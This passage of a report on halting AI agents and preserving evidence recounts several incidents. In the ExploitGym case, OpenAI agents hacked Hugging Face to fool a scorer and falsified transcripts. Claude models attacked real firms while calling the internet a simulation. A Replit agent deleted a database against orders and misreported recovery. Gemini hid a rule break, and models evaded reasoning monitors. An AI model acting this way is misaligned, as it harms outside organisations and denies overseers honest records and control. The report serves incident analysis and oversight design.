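Two days later, OpenAI's security tool raised another alert, this time about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems. These agents ran on a different model, but they had found keys that earlier agents had left in the software store and used them to regain administrator control. Halting the earlier agents would not have removed those keys. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets that OpenAI kept in a protected store.

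OpenAI still had no reason to connect this with Hugging Face until 20 July, when responders searched files saved from an account on an outside storage service that the agents had been using without permission. They found Hugging Face credentials there and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) notes that Hugging Face had already revoked two of them while responding to its own intrusion. Hugging Face said its investigators had also found the storage account and the name of an OpenAI server.

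OpenAI identified its agents four days after Hugging Face's announcement and a week after Hugging Face had stopped them. Either company might have identified them sooner, because Hugging Face had an OpenAI server's name in its evidence by 20 July and OpenAI had transcripts in which hundreds of agents discussed the attack.

The stop itself helped solve the case. Hugging Face had to revoke particular credentials to lock the agents out, and its list of those credentials gave OpenAI something to match. So a stop can reveal a little about an intruder if someone records what they shut off.

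OpenAI took longer still to find everything it needed to stop. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 sections of the software store that agents had used for messages. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the main model's family. They found and shut down one more version on 29 July.

### What changed between July and August

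In its first public account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said its models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain the solutions to the ExploitGym test. It said "all evidence" suggested that the models were intent on solving the test. This interpretation was natural, since agents had downloaded private data about a similar test.

Researchers with access to the agents' reasoning reached a different conclusion. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. METR published their findings as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August 2026, the same day OpenAI released its technical report.

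METR found that within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had already worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But they had also read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag not obtained in the intended way. Many had tasks that nobody could complete that way. The test's creators estimate that this is true of 30% to 40% of the programs in it. The agents searched Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

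As METR understands it, OpenAI had not set up that check. The agents could have passed by simply submitting the flags they had generated.

The correction affects how to prevent a repeat. Believing that the agents were after the answers might have led OpenAI to concentrate on hiding the answers better, which would have done little to stop agents that could already produce them. METR's account suggests other remedies, such as removing impossible tasks and keeping agents from communicating.

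The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that METR counted about 700 agents in the attack, among some 1,200 that used the message board. People had previously thought that one or two agents were responsible. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part before one agent demonstrated a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, and by that afternoon more than 90% were.

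Each of the main findings depended on a different record:

| What people learned | When | Record that supplied it | What remained unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system of AI agents carried out the intrusion | By 16 July | Hugging Face's log of more than 17,000 actions | Which model it used, and who was running it |
| The agents were OpenAI's | 20 July | Credentials in an outside storage account, matched with those Hugging Face had revoked | How many agents took part, and why |
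| About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files | 26 August | A copy of the message board | What agents sent by other routes, or may have deleted before OpenAI made the copy |
| About 700 agents joined the attack | 26 August | Some 1,300 transcripts, which METR matched with the messages | What happened at the end of some runs |
| They mainly wanted clues about the scorer | 26 August | The written reasoning in those transcripts | Any motive the agents did not write down |

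OpenAI had recorded roughly when each run began and ended, but the transcripts it supplied gave no times for individual actions. So METR estimated those times and checked its method against 20 exact ones that OpenAI retrieved. About 7% of the transcripts also contained entries that agents had falsified. The cases METR found were small and obvious experiments, but it can't rule out subtler ones.

The choice of transcripts also affected what METR found. OpenAI first supplied about 285 that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out that this selection was incomplete. On the researchers' third visit, OpenAI gave them almost 1,200, selected by whether an agent had used the message board. METR says the wider access led it to revise and expand its findings significantly.

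One of the biggest stops of the episode is still unexplained. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, the day before Hugging Face shut the agents out, a large share of them stopped running at the same moment. By then, all eleven agents that METR ranked as the attack's main coordinators had stopped. METR thinks an outside process probably ended the runs, but doesn't know which one. Activity on the message board fell sharply afterwards, so the attack was already much weaker when Hugging Face locked the agents out.

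METR also couldn't question the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. Although this was a sensible precaution, it meant the researchers could read what the agents had written but couldn't rerun the model to see what it would have done in slightly different circumstances.

### Four incidents that nobody stopped

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and halted all its cyber tests the same day, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). By the next day, it had found three incidents among 141,006 past test runs. In each, a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems.

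The tests were exercises in which a model had to find a hidden flag at a fictional company. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but an outside firm's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. No person intervened in any of the attacks. The runs ended in other ways:

| Model | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took over another organisation's machine and read one person's private information | It used up its computing budget |
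| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package and used a leaked credential to enter a security firm's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Broke into systems near its intended target on the network | It recognised a real company and stopped |

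PyPI, the public library of Python software, came closest to stopping an attack. Its security system removed Mythos 5's package after about an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. The model continued and was preparing another package when its session ended.

Anthropic notified the three affected organisations on 27 July. It had reached two of them by the time it published its findings three days later, and neither had noticed anything. These organisations depended on Anthropic's transcripts to learn which credentials to replace and which records to check.

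The first search had missed the earliest incident, from January. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, Anthropic says the AI-run search overlooked a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Staff noticed them only in August, while gathering material for METR, an outside organization. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious as the four.

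The January incident also involved a faulty stop. The model had accidentally made its target unreachable, recognised that it could no longer complete the task, and tried to end the run. The command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured the test software. The model tried to end the run seven more times, but it also looked for other ways to reach the target and eventually broke into a machine unrelated to the test. A working off-switch might have prevented this incident, even if only the model had tried to use it.

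The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during one of the institute's own tests. Anthropic notes that in this case the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

### What Anthropic could tell about intent

In July, Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. In their written reasoning, the models often called the internet a simulation, and the company took this as evidence that they believed it. In September it withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models said they believed.

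Anthropic reached its new view partly by rerunning the models. Researchers took a transcript, cut it off just before an important action, changed some of the text and let the model continue. By repeating this many times, they could measure whether changing the evidence altered what the model did. The method avoids the main difficulty with reconstructing an agent's inputs, because the transcript already contains them. Researchers still have to simulate replies from outside systems after the cut, and the model may keep misbehaving just because the transcript shows it already doing so.

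During the incident, Mythos 5's reasoning clearly acknowledged signs of the real internet in only about 1% of its actions. When researchers showed fresh copies of the model the same results one at a time, the copies judged 79% of them to be real.

The researchers then added evidence that the internet was real, just as Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the malicious package. It acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but still went ahead in roughly 45% of runs, as it had before. A plain statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package there, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated place to publish it.

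Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue and had been reckless about the possible harm. The experiments support this conclusion better than the original transcript could, because an honestly mistaken model should have behaved differently once it accepted that the target might be real.

Opus 4.7 had a different problem. Its reasoning identified the target of its attack as a real company but assumed the company had agreed to take part. Extra evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice forbidding access cut the share of runs in which it accessed the company's system from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining access was read-only. An explicit instruction from the operator cut the share to zero. Clearer instructions might have prevented the attack by Opus 4.7, but Mythos 5 would have needed something much harder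 to explain away.

In July, Anthropic had pointed out that its most recent model, the internal research model, stopped on its own after identifying a company as real. When researchers replayed that moment in the experiments and let the model take up to ten more actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of runs. The original outcome may have been luck, although a model with several later chances to stop might still have done so.

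Anthropic found no attempt by any of the models to hide evidence of what they had done. The transcripts are better evidence of whether a model hid something than of what it believed, because deleting a file or writing a false entry is an action, and the transcript records actions unless the agent has tampered with it. There was one small sign that Mythos 5 was not fully candid. When asked whether its actions might cause real harm, it acknowledged the possibility in 13% of ordinary answers, but in 27% when researchers told it that the answer was private.

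The same reasoning that helped investigators could mislead an automated monitor. Anthropic ran one of its after-the-fact monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, and it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, apparently because it took the model's mention of a simulation as evidence that nobody was being harmed. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. But the monitor caught the internal research model's incident only because that model had written about the harm. Investigators therefore need the record both with and without the reasoning.

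### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

An older case shows what can happen when the records are good but the authorities don't see them properly. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The driverless car braked hard, hit her and stopped. Then it started moving again with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour.

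Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find out why. Exponent established from the car's data that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. The car was programmed to pull out of traffic after a side impact, so it did. One of its cameras had captured the woman's legs, but the software neither identified them as part of a person nor tracked them.

The second movement was therefore a safety routine. A car that has been hit from the side is usually safer at the edge of the road than in the middle of a lane, but the software had misjudged the situation. ISO's standard for factory machines requires an emergency stop to stay in force until a person resets it, and a similar rule would have kept the car still. Someone who arrived after the second stop would have seen a stationary car with a woman beneath it, but couldn't have told why the car had moved.

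Cruise had this evidence within hours. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to review its conduct, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said Cruise showed its officials a video that ended at the first stop. The department learned about the dragging from another agency and received the longer footage on 13 October. On 24 October, it suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars.

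Cruise insisted that it had shown the full video. Quinn Emanuel concluded that employees had tried to show it over a video call, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing it clearly. The employees did not mention the dragging aloud. The firm found poor judgment and a hostile attitude to regulators, but not a deliberate plan to mislead them. Cruise was the firm's client, so the finding that there was no deliberate plan deserves some caution.

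Federal authorities judged the written reports more harshly. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay the US road-safety regulator $1.5 million for leaving the dragging out of its crash reports. It later admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a further $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business that December.

### Who held the evidence

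The three cases differ in how much a stop achieved, but in each the most important facts came from records that the company responsible controlled.

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic | Cruise |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the stop achieved | Ended the intrusion at Hugging Face, but not the agents' activity at OpenAI | Prevented new test incidents, months after the first one | Halted the car briefly, before its own software moved it |
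| What only records revealed | Whose agents they were, how many took part, and why | That the incidents had happened at all | Why the car moved again, and what it had failed to recognise |
| Who held the records | OpenAI, apart from Hugging Face's log of the intrusion | Anthropic and its testing partner | Cruise |
| Who else saw them | METR and Redwood Research, on agreed terms | METR, under an agreement announced in September | Regulators, at first incompletely |

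The company's first public account was wrong or incomplete in every case. METR published a different explanation of the motive 36 days after OpenAI gave its own, and Anthropic took several weeks to withdraw its account of what its models had believed. A company that has to decide within a few days whether to restart a system will usually have only its first account to go on, which can be risky, as OpenAI's restart on 7 July showed.

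Outside investigators could correct these accounts only as far as the companies let them. METR had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to ask for each set of data. OpenAI set the period METR could examine, from 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the narrower dates. Under either set of dates, the review excluded the agents' messages in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. It also did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards and response had been adequate.

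OpenAI could also remove information that wasn't already public. METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, these removals left out nothing important to its conclusions. It took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. METR also acknowledges that its researchers knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

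METR's agreement with Anthropic looks broader. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. The first term is eight weeks, and both sides can extend it. Anthropic has also published the Mythos 5 transcript, so other researchers can check its reading of the most serious case.

Hugging Face was the only victim with detailed records of its own, so it could announce the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved, and compare OpenAI's account with its log. At least two of the organisations that Anthropic's models attacked learned what had happened only because Anthropic searched its transcripts and told them. Anthropic began that search only after OpenAI had disclosed an incident of its own.

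## Whether the records can be trusted, read and safely kept

After the Hugging Face incident, METR had to rely on transcripts that OpenAI supplied, and agents had falsified parts of some of them. Any log used after an AI is stopped may likewise have been changed, have been wrong from the start, or be too long for anyone to read. A detailed log also contains other people's secrets, so keeping one creates another risk.

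### Detecting changes to a log

Engineers can make a log tamper-evident, so that altering it leaves signs. They use a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and even a small change to the text gives a different one. Each entry's fingerprint also covers the fingerprint before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

H is the hash function, and h(i) is the fingerprint of entry number i. Suppose the wholesaler's agent makes four payments, and H is a toy function simple enough to check by hand. It adds the payment to the previous fingerprint, multiplies the sum by 37 and keeps the last three digits. The first calculation uses 0 as the previous fingerprint. Later, a dishonest employee changes the second payment from $950 to $95.

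| Entry | Original payment | Original fingerprint | Payment after tampering | Recalculated fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $120 | 440 | $120 | 440 |
| 2 | $950 | 430 | **$95** | 795 |
| 3 | $310 | 380 | $310 | 885 |
| 4 | $75 | 835 | $75 | 520 |

If the employee changes only the payment, anyone who repeats the calculation gets 795 for entry 2, where the log has 430. If he also replaces the 430, the mismatch moves to entry 3. To hide the change, he has to recalculate every later fingerprint. The log is then consistent again, and the only clue left is that it now ends in 520 instead of 835. Somebody the employee can't influence therefore has to keep a record of the 835.

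The toy function has only 1,000 possible fingerprints, so someone could quickly find a false entry that matches. Real systems use functions designed to make that impractical. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes software for controlling what agents may do. The software uses a standard function called SHA-256, recalculates the whole chain on request and reports the first break. It also gives the operator the latest fingerprint to store elsewhere, because without an outside copy, someone with full access could rewrite the entire log undetected.

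The fingerprint needs to be held outside the company, not just on a second server within it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that if the operator alone runs the log, outsiders still have to trust the operator. It suggests outside holders such as timestamping services, public logs and shared ledgers. They need only the fingerprint, so the company can keep the contents private.

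An intruder could still rewrite entries made since the last outside copy. If the freight company sent out a fingerprint every hour, that would be up to about 1,600 of its agent's calls. Sending one every minute would cut that to about 27.

None of this is new or expensive. *NovaFabric* traces the chained fingerprint to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents. Schneier and Kelsey later found a way to protect the entries a machine wrote before an intruder took it over. In schemes of this kind, the machine keeps replacing its secret key and destroying the old one, so the intruder can't forge the earlier entries. Such schemes also suit an agent that behaves well for 1,870 calls and then goes wrong.

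Checking one entry in a very large log doesn't require the whole log either. Engineers can fingerprint the entries in pairs, then fingerprint pairs of those fingerprints, and continue until one fingerprint is left. To prove that an entry belongs to the log, the operator supplies one fingerprint for each level of this tree of fingerprints. The tree for a log of 80 million entries has about 27 levels, and doubling the log adds one more. *Right to History* (2026) cites a result by Crosby and Wallach that a proof for a log of this size takes only about 3 kilobytes. Web browsers already depend on similar logs to expose false website certificates.

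### A sound log with missing or false entries

A chain of fingerprints proves that nobody changed the entries after the program wrote them, but not that the program recorded everything or that what it recorded was true. If the agent sends an email by a route that the program doesn't record, the chain has no gap, because no entry was ever made. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a recorder of this type and explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

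Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that the best protection is a second record with a different writer. A company's mail gateway, the server that every outgoing email must pass through, can provide such a record. Investigators check the agent's log and the gateway's log against each other. An email that appears only in the gateway's log suggests that the agent's log is incomplete, and one that appears only in the agent's log may never have gone out.

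This works only for actions that have to pass the second recorder. An agent that has found its own way onto the internet, as OpenAI's did, may bypass both recorders. Zhao accepts that no set of logs can prove that every action was recorded. A firm can narrow the gap by blocking every unrecorded route, but it has to know about those routes first.

### What the Replit agent said it had done

People often try to find out what an agent did by asking it. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from the coding company Replit. The agent deleted his live database, although he had told it to make no more changes without permission.

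According to Tom's Hardware, the agent admitted violating explicit instructions, gave itself 95 out of 100 on a scale of data catastrophe, and said it had "panicked instead of thinking". LatestLY quotes Lemkin as saying the agent also told him that it had destroyed all versions of the database and that restoring an earlier one was impossible.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, but nobody can check whether the agent "panicked". Lemkin tried the restore function anyway, and it recovered the data. The Stack found that Replit's introductory guide already described the function as covering database changes. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin suspected the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the option.

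The false part of the confession spread as if it were evidence. An early article by Analytics India Magazine reported that the operation was irreversible and that the AI's "own logs" confirmed this. These "logs" were the agent's replies to Lemkin. When a model is asked what it did, it writes new text after the event, which may not draw on any record.

If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that he could restore in one operation. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, improving its restore function and adding a mode in which the agent can only plan. These measures reduce the damage an agent can do or make it easier to undo, without relying on the agent to describe itself accurately.

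### How far to believe written reasoning

Written reasoning is better evidence than a confession, because the model writes it before it acts and usually not for the user. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes an agent, built from an official tutorial, that received an unexpected reply from a tool. The model recognised in its reasoning that a rule forbade what it was about to do and that it could refuse. It broke the rule and hid this from the user, which it had also reasoned about. An investigator who saw only the agent's report to the user would have missed all of this.

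Research on monitoring supports the same view. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) states that reading a model's reasoning can catch far more misbehaviour than watching only its actions and outputs. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers from most of the leading developers, calls reading the reasoning a new and fragile opportunity. The researchers warn that this still misses some misbehaviour, and they ask developers to consider how their training decisions might make the reasoning less informative.

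Google has since made such a mistake. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that penalised a model for taking shortcuts, meaning ways to score well without doing the task as intended. Google unintentionally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the training had worked much better than it had.

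Google treats the result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. This is sensible but may not be enough, because training can affect the reasoning without anyone intending it to. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) cites research in which developers judged only a model's output, and its reasoning still became less open, even on other tasks.

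The newest models add to the doubt, because in September 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that models of the GPT-6 Astra class could evade monitors that read their reasoning. Most of the evidence came from tests in which researchers told the model to evade the monitors. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety rules, and saw no sign that it could hide a chain of reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. A harmful task that requires long reasoning should therefore still leave traces, but a simple one may not.

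Investigators can still use a model's written reasoning. If a model wrote that it knew a rule and meant to break it, that is strong evidence, provided nobody has altered the text. Reasoning that doesn't mention the rule is much weaker evidence of innocence, especially after an incident, when investigators already know something went wrong. They can compare the reasoning with the agent's actions, or rerun the model with altered evidence, as Anthropic did.

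### More text than people can read

A rough estimate shows how much text a large company's agents would produce. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra averages about 27,000 output tokens per task in the firm's tests of AI models, and Gemini 4 Argon about 62,000. A token is about three-quarters of a word. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents, each completing 20 such tasks a day.

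| | At 27,000 tokens a task | At 62,000 tokens a task |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks a day | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Output a day | 5.4 billion tokens | 12.4 billion tokens |
| Storage, at 4 bytes a token | 22 gigabytes | 50 gigabytes |
| Words | 4 billion | 9.3 billion |
| People needed to read it | 34,000 | 78,000 |

The last row assumes that people read 250 words a minute for eight hours. Everyday office tasks may need less text than test questions do. Even so, reading just a tenth of these amounts would keep thousands of people busy, although storing the text is cheap.

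The table leaves out what the agents read, which can be much longer. The program sends the model the whole exchange again at every step, so a log that records it all each time saves the same text repeatedly. In a task of 100 steps that each add 1,000 tokens, the full exchanges total 5.05 million tokens, although only 100,000 of them are new. For the whole company, saving the full exchanges would take about 4 terabytes a day, compared with 80 gigabytes for only the new text. Saving only the new text loses nothing, as long as investigators can put the pieces back in order.

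Only software can read this many records. Ordinary searches can answer questions such as which calls changed a bank account number. Questions about meaning, such as whether an agent knew that it lacked permission, usually need an AI model. The model reading the records need not be as capable as the agent. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that GPT-4o could usefully read the reasoning of o3-mini, a stronger model.

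An AI that reads the records makes its own mistakes. Anthropic's search for incidents missed the transcripts from January, and one of its monitors was misled by Mythos 5's talk of a simulation. A complete log also contains any instructions that an attacker planted. The freight company's log, for example, includes the thief's shipping document, and a thief might add a line to it telling any later reader to report nothing unusual.

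The company can give the reading model no tools, so that planted text can't make it act. It can also have a model from another developer read the same entries, and have people check a random sample of the entries both models judged harmless. But the same text may fool both models, and a small random sample will probably miss an event that happened once in 200,000 tasks. The readers have more time than live monitors, though, and the company can search the log again whenever it learns what to look for.

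### Other people's secrets

A log that can explain an incident contains whatever the agent read. At the wholesaler, that includes customers' addresses, suppliers' prices and perhaps a password someone put in an email. The company can keep its own keys out of the log by recording only their names, but it can't know in advance which other secrets an agent will come across. Redaction software can remove anything that looks like a key or a card number, but it is less likely to recognise a confidential merger plan.

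Removing too much from the records defeats their purpose by hiding what caused an incident. The freight company's trouble came from a few lines in an outside document. A rule to delete all third parties' text would have protected the thief by erasing those lines.

People disagree most about how long to keep the contents. An incident can take months to come to light. Anthropic's happened in January, and staff noticed it in August. If Anthropic had deleted its test transcripts after 30 days, probably nobody would have known. But seven months of customers' conversations would reveal far more to a thief or a curious employee than test transcripts would, and most of them will never help an investigation. Test transcripts and customer conversations could reasonably have different time limits, and the law also sets some limits.

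Stanford Law School's commentary calls for an agent's off-switch to include "immutable logging", which seems to rule out deleting anything. *aiAuthZ* describes a way to delete an entry's contents without breaking the chain. The chain covers a fingerprint of the contents rather than the contents themselves, which the system encrypts and stores beside it. When the retention period ends, the system erases the encrypted contents and records the erasure in the chain. An auditor can still verify that the agent requested an action at 13:52 and whether the system allowed it.

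Erasing the contents protects privacy, but afterwards nobody can learn why the agent asked. The fingerprints may also reveal short, predictable contents. An ordinary computer can fingerprint all 100 million eight-digit account numbers and look for a match. Designers can prevent this by mixing a secret random number into each fingerprint and destroying that number along with the contents.

Perez argues that supervising authorities and independent evaluators need an enforceable right to see the evidence on which a stop depends. Companies have understandable reasons to resist, because the files also hold trade secrets and customers' private information. With *Agent Flight Recorder*, a company encrypts everything by default and can reveal single events, which outsiders can verify are genuine parts of the log.

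But the company still chooses which entries to reveal, and a selection of genuine entries can give a false picture. METR significantly revised its findings about OpenAI's agents after it received a wider set of transcripts. It would be better if the outsider chose the entries, perhaps by naming a time period or drawing them at random, and the company had to justify each refusal.

### Joining the logs of different firms

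The records of one incident are usually split among several firms, often with nothing to connect them. The freight company's log has call 1,902 in run 4471. The haulier's log has a message from the bookings address, which three agents and a dozen employees share. An investigator can match the two entries by time if both clocks are right and the address isn't busy.

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed giving each instance of an AI system its own identifier. An instance is roughly one user's continuous session with the system. They compare the identifier to an aircraft's tail number, which investigators can use to find that aircraft's own history as well as facts about its type. Existing labels are too coarse for this. An account distinguishes between users but not between two agents working for the same user. An access key works with only one service, so it can't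 identify its holder at another. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that a network address may not single out an agent either.

The identifier can also include information such as who runs the agent or which incidents it has been involved in. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests linking each action to the agent's user, developer and deployer. An agent that starts others could pass on its own identifier, so that people who halt the first would know which others to look for.

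An identifier is of little use if anyone can fake it. Chan and colleagues describe three attacks: altering an identifier on its way to the recipient, inventing one in somebody else's name, and attaching a real one to a different agent. Encrypted connections protect against the first, and digital signatures against the second. Protecting against the third requires a signature that ties the identifier to the particular message or action. Even then, the recipient has to trust whoever issued the identifier.

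With working identifiers, the haulier could have asked the freight company about run 4471 within minutes. Identifiers probably would not have helped Hugging Face as much. OpenAI's agents were using stolen credentials on a network they were not supposed to reach, and an intruder has no reason to identify itself. People who run models on their own machines can also leave identifiers out. A service could slow down or limit agents that present none. Chan and colleagues suggest this for financial transactions, though they want such agents to keep some access.

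Identifiers can also reduce users' privacy. If an assistant presents the same one to a pharmacy, a bank and a dating site, the three could combine what they know about its user. Chan and colleagues propose showing each recipient only the information it needs, and perhaps revealing the user's identity only to the authorities. They acknowledge that a recipient can pass information on and a data breach could make it public. They recommend only limited experiments for now. In November 2025 the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) said it was too early to know whether such schemes would work on a large scale.

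### Testing what the records can prove

Much of the argument about whether people can rely on records is too general to settle, so Zhao proposes testing one claim at a time. Before anyone opens a log, the company states which policy the claim refers to, which actions and dates it covers, which records would settle it, who writes those records, and what would count as proof.

In Zhao's invented example, a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. A stricter version of the claim says that every such email sent with an attachment in March has an approval on a separate authorisation server. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window and the gateway recorded the delivery, but the server has no approval. If the server's log is complete, that email contradicts the claim. For another, the server's log disappeared when the firm moved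 its storage, so nobody can tell whether the email was approved. To support the claim, the firm would need evidence about every email it covers. Disproving such a claim is therefore much easier than proving it, and "all our agents' actions are logged" is among the hardest claims to prove.

Companies could test their records with an exercise. Organisers would run agents on a copy of a firm's systems and secretly keep a full account of what happened. They would delete some of the firm's log entries, falsify others and let a few actions bypass the log. Investigators would then reconstruct the events from the firm's records alone, and the organisers would count what they got right. Repeating the exercise without the agents' written reasoning, with the records' contents erased after 30 days, or with one firm refusing to help would measure how much less investigators get right in each case.

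Developers could do something similar for reasoning by giving each new model the same hidden opportunities to break a rule and publishing the share of its violations that it mentioned in its reasoning. If that share keeps falling, investigators will have to rely more on records of actions.

Even perfect records would leave some questions open. For example, a server's records can prove that somebody clicked "approve" at 10:02, but not that the person had read the attachment.

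## What laws require of stops and records, and whether reporting leads to learning

No AI law required OpenAI to build its system for halting research jobs or to keep the transcripts that METR used to explain the Hugging Face breach. Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI, mainly from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop a system or be able to stop one.

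Three of the seven apply to a system while it is running: the European Union's AI Act, Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, and a Korean law on "intelligent informatization". The other four restrict a service or permission to use it. For example, California's AI Transparency Act requires a developer to revoke a customer's licence if the customer has changed the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-made. The developer must do this within 96 hours, but the system keeps running for every other customer.

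Perez also read the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, and found that none commits the company to being able to halt a model already in use. OpenAI described its halting system the month after he finished, so developers can probably do more than they have promised, though they could drop any ability they aren't required to keep.

### The European Union's stop button

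Most of the AI Act's rules on stopping and logging apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI used for listed purposes, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The hospital's prescribing agent might qualify. The wholesaler's invoice agent probably would not, even though it can send the firm's money to a fraudster.

In the European Commission's online edition of the EU AI Act, *Article 14* requires the provider, the company that puts a system on the market, to let the people overseeing the system interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. The Act doesn't define a safe state. Under *Article 26*, if the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and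 the national authority.

Perez's main objection is that the deployer decides for itself whether the risk is serious enough. No public authority can shut a system down itself. National authorities can order a recall, which under the Act may include disabling a system already in use, but they have to evaluate the system first. The Act also sets out which companies must inform which others, but not who should halt what, and nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped.

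The duty to make a system stoppable can also fall on a company with less control over it than the original developer. A firm that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it becomes the provider and takes over this duty, even though the original developer may still run the underlying model.

### Logs and incident reports under the AI Act

Under the Act, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The Act lists minimum contents for these logs only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or bodies. Those logs must show when someone used the system, which database it searched, what input produced a match, and who checked the result. For other high-risk systems, *Article 12* requires logs to record events "relevant for" spotting risks and monitoring the system. A provider could argue that a list of calls meets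 this requirement, although in the freight example such a list was enough to save the container but not to find the cause.

Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and activemind.legal's *Article 19* gives the same minimum for providers. Other laws, especially on personal data, can change that period. Six months is short for an incident that goes unnoticed. Anthropic's staff found the January incident in August, and a company that kept its logs for only six months would have deleted the January ones by then.

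Providers also have to report serious incidents, which the Act defines as those that result in death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Under *Article 73*, the provider must report as soon as it has established a likely link between the system and the harm, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days if someone has died, and two days for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The provider may submit an incomplete report first if a full one follows.

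The provider must then investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system during the investigation in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. This is the closest the Act comes to a rule on preserving evidence. It would discourage a company from retraining a faulty model before anyone had examined it, but it does not require anyone to save the text in a model's context, which an abrupt halt can destroy.

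### Postponed dates and general-purpose models

The duties to provide a stop button, suspend use and keep logs do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed purposes and a year later for regulated products. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026. It moved the start dates to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The European Parliament backed the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, so that the necessary standards and support would be ready first.

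The start date for incident reports is less clear. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026, and ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* does not include Article 73 among the postponed provisions. But only providers of high-risk systems have to report, and the rules that define high-risk systems start in December 2027. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the later dates for reporting too, which is probably right in practice.

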